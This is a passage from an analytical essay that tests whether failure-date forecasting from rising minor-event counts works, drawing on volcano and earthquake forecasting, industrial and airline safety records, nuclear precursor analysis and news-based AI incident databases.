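| July 2024 | Before the end of 2025 | No eruption |
| December 2025 | Before the end of 2026 | No eruption by 10 November 2026 |

The first forecast succeeded because the volcano was swelling quickly and steadily. The rate of swelling has kept changing since then, and the expected eruption date has changed with it. Chadwick and Nooner admit that they have repeatedly "moved the goalposts" and that anyone who keeps doing so will eventually be right without proving much.

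Earthquake counts did not make clear whether Axial was about to erupt. In June 2025 the volcano had more than 2,000 earthquakes in one day, then the number fell to around 100 a day. The forecast drew three waves of press coverage that year, although Chadwick and Nooner saw no change at the volcano that would explain them.

Chadwick and Nooner's forecast for 2026 uses the number of earthquakes per centimetre of uplift. Dividing by uplift corrects for how hard the magma is pushing, much as dividing AI incidents by usage corrects for how much people use the systems. There were about 2,200 earthquakes a day before the 2015 eruption and about 300 at the end of 2025, but the seafloor was also rising about four times as fast in 2015. Per centimetre of uplift, the gap is much smaller, with about 10,000 earthquakes before the eruption and roughly 5,500 to 7,300 at the end of 2025. They expect an eruption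 once the figure stays near 10,000, a threshold based on a single earlier eruption. At the current rate of uplift, that would take about 500 earthquakes a day.

The *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* is a separate test that Lei and Sornette are running with Chadwick, Nooner and others. They fit their log-periodic curve to the uplift and to a running total of the square roots of the earthquakes' energies. This total is a compromise between counting every earthquake equally and adding up the energy, which a few large earthquakes would dominate. They leave out earthquakes too small for the network to detect reliably. If the fitted exponent doesn't show the rate approaching infinity, they don't count the result as a forecast, which usefully keeps them from taking an eruption date from every curve they fit.

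The team seals each forecast and publishes only a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any later change can be detected. The first forecast dates from 8 November 2025 and the twelfth from 8 November 2026. The team will release them after the next eruption, or later if they prove wrong. This prevents the researchers from hiding failures, but they plan to define success only after the release, so they could choose a generous definition. All twelve forecasts also concern the same eruption, so they will provide only one test of the method.

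## Tectonic earthquakes: many faults and no single rupture

A volcano is a single system to monitor, but large tectonic earthquakes come from networks of faults that can stretch for hundreds of kilometres. From the late 1980s, seismologists tried to extend time-to-failure forecasting to whole regions. The results looked good for years, until a test published in 2008 found the same pattern in artificial earthquake records that contained no build-up. A regional earthquake count combines events from many separate faults, so it is a closer parallel to an AI incident count than a slope or a glacier is.

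### Accelerating moment release

Bufe and Varnes (1990), in *Time-to-Failure Analysis of Seismicity Preceding the 1989 Loma Prieta Earthquake*, assumed that activity in a region grows as an inverse power of the time left before a large earthquake, and showed that this is Voight's relation in another form. Varnes had first tried the idea in 1988 with a pocket calculator, fitting the northern California earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more since 1927, and got a failure date of 1996. The Loma Prieta earthquake, of about magnitude 7, struck on 18 October 1989. When Bufe and Varnes refitted the same data by computer afterwards, the date moved to the start of 1990. Their *Predictive modeling of the seismic cycle of the greater San Francisco Bay* (1993) concluded that the earthquake "should have been predictable" to within two years, although its location was not. But the forecast made before the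 earthquake was about six years late.

These fits mostly used a running total of the square roots of the earthquakes' energies, known as Benioff strain. On this measure, one magnitude 6 earthquake counts as much as 32 of magnitude 4. When Bufe and Varnes tried plain event counts, few of the fits produced a date. That is discouraging for applying the method to AI incidents, because the data are usually plain counts.

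In 1998, Bowman, Ouillon and colleagues, in *An Observational Test of the Critical Earthquake Concept*, moved from single cases to a complete set, the eight earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more along the San Andreas system since 1950. Around each epicentre they drew a circle and enlarged it step by step. At each size they fitted the Benioff strain, ε, with a straight line, which means steady activity, and with an accelerating curve:

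ε(t) = A + B · (t_c − t)^m

Here t_c is the date of the large earthquake, B is negative and m is less than 0.8. C is the typical error of the curve divided by that of the line, so it is small if activity accelerated. They kept the circle with the lowest C. All eight earthquakes had a C of 0.7 or less, and larger earthquakes tended to have larger circles. This pattern became known as accelerating moment release.

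Such a search can create a pattern by itself, so Bowman and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random catalogues. Nearly half gave a C below 0.7. A single success was therefore weak evidence, but they estimated the probability of eight successes out of eight by chance at (1/2)^8, or 0.4 percent.

The fits used the known date and magnitude of each large earthquake, so they did not test forecasting. When the researchers let the magnitude and the exponent vary for two of the eight earthquakes, the best fits showed activity slowing down.

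### The 2008 test

Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, first took the same eight earthquakes and looked for the circle and starting year that gave the clearest deceleration instead of acceleration. They found deceleration for every earthquake, each time with a C below 0.7. The table compares their choices for five of the eight with those Bowman and colleagues made to find acceleration.

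| Earthquake | Acceleration: radius and period | Deceleration: radius and period |
|---|---|---|
| San Fernando, 1971 | 100 km, 4 years | 420 km, 21 years |
| Coalinga, 1983 | 175 km, 3 years | 140 km, 12 years |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 200 km, 79 years | 300 km, 7 years |
| Landers, 1992 | 150 km, 22 years | 120 km, 49 years |
| Northridge, 1994 | 73 km, 2 years | 120 km, 6 years |

The San Fernando record can give both results, depending on the year it starts. The area had few earthquakes between 1956 and 1968. A record that starts in 1967 has this lull at the beginning, so activity seems to accelerate, while one that starts in 1950 has it later, so activity seems to slow down. Hardebeck and colleagues tried 50 radii and every starting year from 1950 in their own search for acceleration. For an earthquake in the early 1990s, that gives about 2,000 combinations, enough that some will show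 almost any trend.

They then compared the real record of 42 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in California and Nevada since 1950 with four kinds of artificial catalogue. None of the artificial catalogues had any acceleration built in, and the researchers searched them all in the same way. One kind had random times and places, and another had random times but real places. The other two included realistic aftershocks and differed only in how the researchers assigned magnitudes.

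The real record showed significantly more acceleration than the catalogues without aftershocks, which agrees with Bowman and colleagues' findings, but not significantly more than the catalogues with aftershocks. Clustering and a free choice of window are enough to produce the pattern, because a cluster of earthquakes late in the chosen period bends the curve upwards and a large earthquake is more likely while a cluster is active.

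The calculation of 0.4 percent was also wrong, because it treated the eight results as independent. They came from one catalogue, so a single cluster could contribute to the apparent build-up before several large earthquakes. For the 1952 Kern County earthquake, Bowman and colleagues had also used records going back to 1910, when the network missed many earthquakes. Detection improved over the following decades, which alone would have made activity seem to rise.

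A fixed rule for the size of the circle would remove much of the freedom to search. Bowman and colleagues had proposed that the radius grows with the magnitude of the coming earthquake. When Hardebeck and colleagues applied that rule, with a similar one for the period, none of the eight earthquakes had a C below 0.7. The rule itself turned out to be an artefact of the minimum magnitude Bowman and colleagues chose. They had ignored earthquakes more than two magnitudes below the main one, so for a large earthquake they counted only fairly large events, which are rare, and needed a wider circle to find enough of them. With the same minimum magnitude for all eight earthquakes, the relationship between radius and magnitude disappeared.

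The idea still has defenders, notably Arnaud Mignan. In *Testing the accelerating moment release (AMR) hypothesis in areas of high stress*, Guilhem, Bürgmann and colleagues (2013) summarise his argument that the signal before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy became significant only when the analysis included earthquakes below magnitude 3.4. Hardebeck and colleagues had used only magnitude 4 and above. Mignan also argues that acceleration need not come before every large earthquake. Both points are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because networks miss small earthquakes most often and a signal that appears only sometimes needs many cases to confirm it. Responding to an earlier paper by Mignan and a co-author, Greenhough, Bell and Main (2009) objected in *Comment on "Relationship between accelerating seismicity and quiescence"* that many reported accelerations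 were too weak to rule out other explanations.

Guilhem and colleagues fixed the radius, period and magnitude range of their search in advance, so a forecaster could have carried it out. They looked for changes in earthquake activity in southern California from 1955 to 2005, and compared the results with large earthquakes and with a model of how stress had built up over two centuries. They found no convincing link between the changes in activity and areas of high stress.

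Interest in the idea that a region approaches one critical point has since fallen. Mignan (2018), in *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus*, sorted 101 papers on accelerating seismicity by the explanation they favoured. Of the 86 published up to 2010, 58 percent assumed a critical process or claimed to demonstrate one, compared with 20 percent of the 15 published later.

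### Why a region is not a sample in a press

A region has no single failure date, which would be a problem even for a search without free choices. Unlike a rock sample, a region contains many faults, each with its own strength and stress. When one slips, it reduces the stress on some neighbouring faults and increases it on others, so the faults do not approach failure together.

Robinson, Zhou and colleagues (2005), in *Precursory accelerating seismic moment release (AMR) in a synthetic seismicity catalog*, simulated 256 interacting faults, which avoids the gaps in real records. They examined the periods before 18 of the largest simulated earthquakes, and the accelerating curve fitted significantly in only 5.

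Seismologists also cannot agree in advance on which earthquake is the final one. Bufe and Varnes treated Loma Prieta as the failure, but they also suggested that it might be part of a longer build-up to the next great earthquake, as they thought the 1868 Hayward fault earthquake was to the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. When they fitted data up to 1980 from only the central part of their region, they got a failure date of 1985, which is closer to the magnitude 6.2 Morgan Hill earthquake of 1984 than to Loma Prieta. A forecaster with that result could have counted either earthquake as a success.

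A single stretch of fault is closer to being one body. According to Guilhem and colleagues, the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault ruptured in earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934, 1966 and 2004. The gaps range from 12 to 38 years. The fault starts loading again after each earthquake, so there is no final rupture.

### Triggering and the ETAS model

The standard description of clustering is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which Hardebeck and colleagues used for their realistic catalogues. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, calls models of this type the most popular in earthquake forecasting. A simple version, without locations, gives the expected rate of earthquakes as

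rate(t) = μ + Σ k · 10^(M_i − M₀) / (t − t_i + c)^p

The background rate μ covers earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. The sum runs over every past earthquake i, with time t_i and magnitude M_i. Each one raises the rate immediately, and the effect then fades as a power of the time since it occurred. An earthquake one unit larger in magnitude triggers ten times as many others. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model, and k, c and p come from fitting the model to real aftershocks.

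The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude at random from the usual size distribution, regardless of the earthquakes before it. With a b-value of 1, one in ten is at least one magnitude unit above M₀, and one in a thousand is at least three units above. A triggered earthquake can therefore be larger than the one that triggered it, in which case seismologists relabel the earlier one a foreshock. On this view, a large earthquake starts the same way as a small one and happens to keep growing.

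The values that Hardebeck and colleagues used for California show how often this happens. With M₀ = 2.5, k = 0.008, c = 0.095 days and p = 1.34, adding up the fading effect over all later time gives

k · c^(1−p) / (p − 1) ≈ 0.05

direct aftershocks for an earthquake of magnitude 2.5. An earthquake of magnitude 5.5 triggers a thousand times as many, about 52, but only one in a thousand of those reaches magnitude 5.5. The two factors cancel at every magnitude. Any earthquake therefore has about a 5 percent chance of directly triggering one at least as large as itself, and about a 0.5 percent chance of triggering one at least a magnitude larger.

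Triggered earthquakes can trigger others. The review *Prediction* (2010) estimates that at least 60 percent of earthquakes, and perhaps as many as 99 percent, are triggered by earlier ones. This share equals n, the average number of earthquakes that each one triggers directly. The corresponding number in a fibre bundle is the average number of further breaks that each break causes, and the bundle collapses when it reaches 1. A background earthquake and all its descendants number 1/(1 − n) on average, which is 2.5 if n is 0.6 and 100 if n is 0.99. Small events make further ones more likely, as the second of the five conditions requires, but in the usual ETAS model n stays fixed below 1, so every cluster dies out and there is no failure date.

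Small earthquakes are still useful for estimating odds. California and Nevada averaged 67 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year between 1950 and 2005. With a b-value of 1, one in a hundred of these should reach magnitude 6, or about 38 over the 56 years. The actual count was 42. In an average month, the expected number of magnitude 7 earthquakes is about 0.006. A swarm that makes the month ten times as active raises that number to 0.06. The increase is a real warning, but most such swarms will end without a large earthquake.

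### Foreshocks

If a large earthquake can be an aftershock of a smaller one, activity should rise on average before large earthquakes even when no fault is weakening. *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity* derives this from the ETAS model, in which the average rate before a mainshock grows as 1/(t_c − t)^p′. If p′ were exactly 1, this would be the curve that the inverse-rate method extends to a failure date. The average rate rises because it includes only sequences that led to a mainshock, and mainshocks are more likely when recent activity has been high.

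The rise therefore appears only when researchers combine many sequences, as with the averaged earthquake records at volcanoes. A forecaster has only the sequence in progress, and *Mainshocks are aftershocks of conditional foreshocks* adds that any one sequence is unlikely to show the rise.

Real foreshocks mostly fit this account. *Properties of Foreshocks and Aftershocks of the Non-Conservative SOC Olami-Feder-Christensen Model* reports that ETAS predictions agree well with earthquakes in southern California, including the tendency of foreshocks to move towards the site of the mainshock. The review *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more studies, but says the predictive value of foreshocks is still highly controversial. One reason is that comparisons with ETAS depend on the smallest magnitude included and on how many earthquakes the seismic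 network missed just after a large one.

Some researchers think that some foreshocks come from the fault preparing to break. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) adds such a process to ETAS. In the extended model, a slowly developing instability produces both the foreshocks and the final earthquake, so the foreshocks do not cause the earthquake. Foreshocks of this kind would be more like the cracks in a rock sample, because they would belong to one body with one final failure. The model shows what such foreshocks would look like, but it cannot establish that real faults prepare in this way, because it assumes the preparation.

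Other studies look for changes over years. *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2025) examines a lull in activity and a later increase. To avoid one of the errors in the earlier work, it accepts a change only if an ETAS model with separate settings before and after the change fits clearly better than a single model, even with an extra penalty for searching for the date. But it covers one earthquake, studied afterwards, and a theory that treats both lulls and increases as warnings can fit many records. Hardebeck and colleagues cite a 1988 study of 32 earthquakes in California and Japan, in which activity rose significantly before four, fell significantly before three and did not change significantly before the other 25.

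Seismic clusters are hard to use as warnings in practice because, as Zaccagnino and Doglioni (2024) note in *Updates on a possible statistical approach to the identification of preparatory phases*, only a very small percentage trigger a damaging earthquake. They compare the clusters that do with those that don't, to see whether anything distinguishes them beforehand. Including the harmless clusters is the right design for measuring false alarms, though this comparison too is retrospective.

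### Falling b-values

Rock samples often show a falling b-value before they break, and some seismologists have reported the same before great earthquakes. One explanation is that stress on the fault is rising, but Lei and Sornette point out that cascades of triggering also account for it. Larger earthquakes trigger more earthquakes, so the ones before a mainshock are larger than average. *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity* predicts that this adds a second power law, with a lower exponent, to the usual size distribution. A falling b-value found by looking back from a mainshock is therefore weak evidence that the fault was about to break.

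Using the b-value as a live warning also takes a lot of data. The standard error of a b-value is roughly the value divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes, or 10 percent for 100 earthquakes. Detecting a 10 percent drop at two standard errors takes about 400 earthquakes. California and Nevada together take six years to produce that many of magnitude 4 or more. Seismologists can reach that number sooner by including smaller earthquakes, but networks miss many of these just after a large shock, which makes large earthquakes seem more common and lowers the measured b-value. News coverage that picks up serious AI incidents and misses minor ones would distort a severity distribution in the same direction.

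### Many failing bodies in one count

Suppose, generously, that every fault did behave like an ideal rock sample, with a rate of small events equal to k divided by its time left. Adding up the faults would still remove the acceleration. Let their failure dates be spread evenly, with ρ failures a year. The number of faults with between τ and τ + dτ years left is then ρ · dτ, and each produces k/τ events a year. Counting all faults with between ε and T years left, the total rate is

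R = ∫ (k/τ) · ρ dτ = ρk · ln(T/ε)

The total rate stays constant over time because, as some faults fail and drop out of the count, others enter it with T years left. The shape of the individual curves does not affect this. Each fault produces k · ln(T/ε) small events while it is counted, so the total rate is the number of failures a year multiplied by the number of small events per failure.

If k = 10, T = 10 years and ε = 0.01 years (about four days), each fault produces 69 small events on its way to failure. With 200 failures a year, the total is about 13,800 events a year. A fault four days from failure produces events at a rate of 1,000 a year, a thousand times its starting rate but only 7 percent of the total. With two failures a year, the total averages 138 events a year, and the same fault would stand out clearly. Pooling therefore hides an approaching failure only if there are many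 faults. With a few, the count jumps shortly before each one fails, though it does not show which one is responsible.

Now let the number of faults grow exponentially at a rate g, so that failures at date u come at a rate of ρ₀ · e^(gu). A fault with τ years left at date t fails at t + τ, and the total becomes

R(t) = e^(gt) · kρ₀ · ∫ (e^(gτ)/τ) dτ

The integral, taken from ε to T, is a constant. The total therefore grows exponentially at the same rate as the number of faults. It has no failure date, although each fault does. As with the exponential series in the first section, the forecast failure date stays a fixed time ahead, here 1/g years, or about 17 months if the number of faults doubles every year.

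Both results require failure dates that are spread out over time. If one cause drives many bodies towards failure at the same time, their accelerations add up and the total rises towards a shared date. A flaw common to many copies of one AI model might have this effect, but only if each copy's incidents were accelerating towards a failure.

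## Workplaces, airlines and nuclear plants: minor incidents and major accidents

A mine or an airline can become safer after a minor incident because people can find the cause and fix it, whereas recording a small earthquake does not make a fault safer. Such repairs break one of the five conditions. A rising count of incidents is also ambiguous, since the workplace may be getting more dangerous or its staff may have started to report more. Since the 1930s, safety researchers have studied how minor incidents relate to major ones.

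### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich published an analysis of about 50,000 workplace incidents. For every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents in which nobody was hurt. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many also assume that minor and major incidents have similar causes, and that removing the causes of minor incidents will therefore prevent deaths.

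This is a forecast from a size distribution, so it can give the odds of a major accident but not its date. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, summarise the objections. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. A study in healthcare found no fixed ratio, and the critic Fred Manuele argues that many deaths happen with no minor incidents beforehand to warn of them. Earlier studies also pooled many workplaces, and a ratio for a whole industry does not show that the sites with the most minor incidents have the most deaths.

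Yorio and Moore therefore followed individual sites, using official records of 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal year.

| One more of these in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incident types |
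|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing more than first aid | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect came from the size of the mine, because a mine with more workers has more of every kind of incident. Mines that went on to have a death averaged ten times as many lost-time injuries in the previous year as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked.

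The remaining effects are small in absolute terms. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 0.31 percent of mines had a death in a given year. One more disabling injury would raise that to about 0.43 percent, and one more event without injury would raise it to about 0.32 percent.

Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury. They seem to have divided one percentage by the other, but odds ratios multiply. Since 1.08 to the power of 25 is about 6.8, the figure should be about 25.

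Events without injury remained a significant predictor, but lost-time injuries did not. This may be because about three-quarters of the events without injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face, and the same kind of fall can kill a miner standing underneath. Lost-time injuries such as sprained ankles may not share a mechanism with deaths in this way.

The mine data do not form Heinrich's triangle. They contain 99,643 lost-time injuries but only 22,140 events without injury, because the law requires mines to report only certain kinds of injury-free events. Yorio and Moore found a triangle when they grouped mines by the number of working days lost. But they tried several groupings and reported those that best separated the effects, the kind of search that misled the earthquake researchers.

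They conclude that no fixed ratio exists and that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, though by an unknown amount. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also finds that minor incidents can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats. It uses data from the same regulator, so it adds little independent support.

### Texas City

An injury count can miss a coming disaster if the disaster and the injuries have different causes. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injuring 180.

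In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever", according to the 2007 report by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents. Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever. BP's executives had considered intervening further there but did not, because injury rates had improved.

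The injury rate mostly measured accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. BP's formula also counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 hardly affected the rate. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker also found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires, explosions and leaks (Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*). The panel wrote in its own report that a long period without such an accident can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

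Other minor events did give a warning. Leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Of these eight, three were not in any BP database, and the refinery investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's restarts.

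Even the right count would not have predicted the date of the explosion. A straight line through the inverse of the two yearly leak totals reaches zero in spring 2008, three years too late. Two points are far too few for a real test, but there is also no reason to expect more data to give a better result, because the leaks came from a refinery with about 30 process units and the explosion began in one of them, through a particular combination of mistakes and broken instruments.

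One document, the site's safety plan of 15 March 2005, did include a time limit, warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The warning was a better guide than the injury rate, though it was a modest forecast for a site where 23 workers had died in 30 years.

### Airline incidents and passenger deaths

Airlines make it possible to compare companies that do the same job. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang asked whether airlines with more non-fatal incidents were also more likely to kill their passengers. They measured the risk of death as

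Q = V / N

where N is the number of flights. V adds up the share of passengers killed on each flight, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills a fifth of those on board counts as 0.2. Q is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it.

They compared Q with the number of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures for the major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean they have no straight-line relationship.

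| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly lower death rates. In earlier slides with the same figures, Barnett (1997) pointed out that leaving out the minor events made the measure worse. Under Heinrich's triangle, one would expect this to improve the measure, since serious accidents should be the closest to fatal ones.

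These numbers are too weak to show that incidents make an airline safer. There were probably fewer than twenty airlines, and even with twenty, a correlation between -0.44 and 0.44 would not be statistically significant. Fatal crashes are also so rare that Q is a very noisy measure. USAir accounted for more than half of V among the established national airlines between 1987 and 1996, yet Barnett and Wang calculate an 11 percent chance that some airline would have so large a share even if all were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's Q had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. Six years of data could therefore miss a link between incidents and deaths. The comparison does show that a passenger could not have used incident rates to choose a safer airline.

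Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major US airlines, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. Because the incident rate is per flight, growth in air travel does not explain the increase. Someone extending the inverse rate in the mid-1980s would have forecast a failure around the end of the 1990s, though no single event could have counted as the failure of the whole airline industry.

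### When more reports mean better safety

More complete reporting could produce a pattern like this, especially if it helps airlines to find and fix problems. Suppose a company has 100 hazardous events a year and its staff report half of them. It then introduces a scheme under which staff report every event, and each report leads to a repair that lowers the rate of events by one percent. If r is the number of events per year, then

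dr/dt = −0.01 · r²

This is Voight's relation with α = 2 and a minus sign, so the inverse rate rises in a straight line and never reaches zero:

1/r = 1/100 + 0.01 · t

where t is the number of years since the scheme began. The rate halves in the first year, and the yearly totals are as follows.

| Year | Actual events | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 100 | 50 |
| First year | 69 | 69 |
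| Second year | 41 | 41 |
| Third year | 29 | 29 |

In the first year the number of reports rises by more than a third, while the number of hazardous events falls by almost a third. A new reporting scheme for AI incidents could also increase reports while hazardous events become less frequent. Reports fall in later years, but they would also fall if the company repaired nothing and its staff gradually stopped reporting, so a low count is ambiguous too.

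The CSB cites the psychologist James Reason, who argues that people report mistakes only if they trust the organisation. Managers should protect those who report and punish only reckless behaviour. Texas City had a policy with this aim, but the head of the site also used punishment more to create a "culture of discipline". The 2005 safety plan noted that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The record-low injury rate may therefore have been partly due to underreporting.

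Reports also have to lead to repairs. At the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only 33 percent of the actions recommended by its investigations of leaks, fires and similar incidents. Workers told consultants that dangerous conditions they had reported persisted because managers did not want to shut down a unit.

Automatic records avoid some of these problems. Nobody at Texas City reported the high liquid levels during earlier restarts, but the refinery's computers stored the readings, and investigators recovered them after the explosion. A count based on such logs does not rely on people being willing to report incidents, but someone still has to look at the data.

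### Core-damage probabilities from precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses minor events differently. For each one, it estimates how likely the event was to lead to reactor core damage. This calculation works for a single event and needs no trend or failure date.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events, and NRC staff pick out those that might have come close to an accident. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the staff calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that had failed. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

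A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 2 percent of the time, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without them and fails 5 percent of the time. If all three fail, the operators still have a chance to restore power, but they are too late 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

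0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million. If one generator was already out of service, the first factor disappears and the probability is 200 in a million, fifty times higher. A shared fault also matters. If one generator failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the original probability more than triples.

Now suppose that the outside power stays on, but a test reveals that one generator has been broken for 94 days. If the plant loses outside power on average 0.03 times a year, the added probability is

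(0.000200 − 0.000004) × 0.03 × 94/365 ≈ 0.0000015

or 1.5 in a million. The NRC classes a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, so this one would just qualify. It calls a precursor important from 100 in a million and significant from 1,000 in a million.

These inputs are invented, but their sizes are realistic. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a probability of 4 in a million for a loss of outside power at South Texas Project Unit 1 in July 2024. Operators filed 165 event reports that year, and NRC staff selected 24 for closer analysis. The final list of ten precursors also includes one fault that inspectors found.

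The number of precursors is a poor measure of risk. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a 6 in a million probability of leading to core damage, higher than that of the power loss at South Texas. The NRC did not class the fire as a precursor because the threshold for events that disturb the reactor varies between plants, and Waterford's was 18 in a million. At Susquehanna, one broken generator counted as two precursors because it affected two reactors.

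South Texas shows how misleading a trend in the count could be. The site had one precursor in 1993 and no others until 2024, when it had three within six months. Those three would look alarming on an inverse-rate plot, even though their probabilities, one of which is preliminary, add up to less than 1 in 50,000.

Across all US plants, Hunter lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total estimated risk. On average, each of these two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others. Like the largest bursts in a fibre bundle, they would barely affect a simple count of events.

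Neither the number of precursors nor the total risk shows a significant trend over the decade. Generator failures rose to 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record from 1990 to 1992, but this increase is not statistically significant either. Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that safety programmes are working. That may be right, but 74 events are too few to reveal a moderate change. Even a 50 percent increase in precursors between the first and second halves of the decade could easily have been due to chance. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released in June 2026, extends the series by a year.

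The method relies on a detailed model of each plant. Engineers know which safeguards prevent a power loss from leading to core damage, and they have test records showing how often each one fails. The method assigns no probability to accidents that develop in ways the model leaves out. Applying it to AI incidents would require a similar list of safeguards, with a measured failure rate for each.

The probabilities are also hard to check against real accidents. Each of the 72 less serious precursors had a probability below 100 in a million, so their sum is less than 0.0072. These 72 make up about 35 percent of the total risk, so the expected number of core-damage accidents from all 74 precursors is about 0.02 at most. None occurred in that decade. Even if the NRC's estimates were ten times too low, the chance of no accident would still have been at least 80 percent, so we cannot rule out an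 error of that size from the accident record.

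## AI incidents counted from news reports

Nuclear plants must report minor events, but most companies that use AI don't have to, so the best-known public records of AI incidents come from news stories. The inverse-rate method, applied to one of these records, predicts a failure in April 2027. The same calculation done a year earlier would have predicted one in April 2026.

### How a news story becomes an incident

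The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. They group all reports of the same event under one number. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's founder, gives the number of reports in May 2026, which is about four per incident. The editors follow a growing set of rules, so the threshold for inclusion can change.

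The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largely automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Since November 2024, the monitor has taken events from a news service called Event Registry and used language models to classify them, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event is an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if one could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 the monitor's hazards included a speech by China's minister of state security and a television interview with the head of Anthropic, so a count that includes hazards partly measures how often people warn about AI.

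Neither database sets a level of harm that separates minor incidents from major failures. One possible threshold is in an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the largest AI developers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give it as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Even this threshold is hard to apply. One AIID entry concerns a Google alert system that reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The entry counts as one incident, and nobody knows how many lives the warnings would have saved.

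Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AIID lists the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord's moderation system as one incident, but lists the crashes of two delivery robots into Chicago bus shelters two days apart as two separate incidents.

### A failure date that recedes

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, 56.4 percent more than the year before, which implies about 149 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) repeats the 2024 total and reports 362 for 2025. For the table, each total was taken as the rate in the middle of its year, and a straight line was extended through each pair of inverse rates.

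| Year | Incidents | Growth | Inverse rate | Failure date from this year and the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 | – | 0.0067 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | 56% | 0.0043 | April 2026 |
| 2025 | 362 | 55% | 0.0028 | April 2027 |

The forecast moved back by a year in a year. To see why, suppose that one year has N incidents and the next has r times as many. The inverse rates are 1/N and 1/(rN), so in one year the line falls by

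1/N − 1/(rN) = (r − 1) / (rN)

It still has 1/(rN) to fall. Dividing this by the yearly fall gives the time left after the second point:

time left = 1 / (r − 1) years

N cancels out, so the time left depends only on the growth ratio, r. At 55 percent growth a year, r is 1.55 and the forecast failure is always about 1.8 years after the latest point, whether there were 100 incidents that year or 100,000. The forecast date also depends on the counting interval. With monthly counts and the same annual growth, the forecast failure is always about 2.2 years away.

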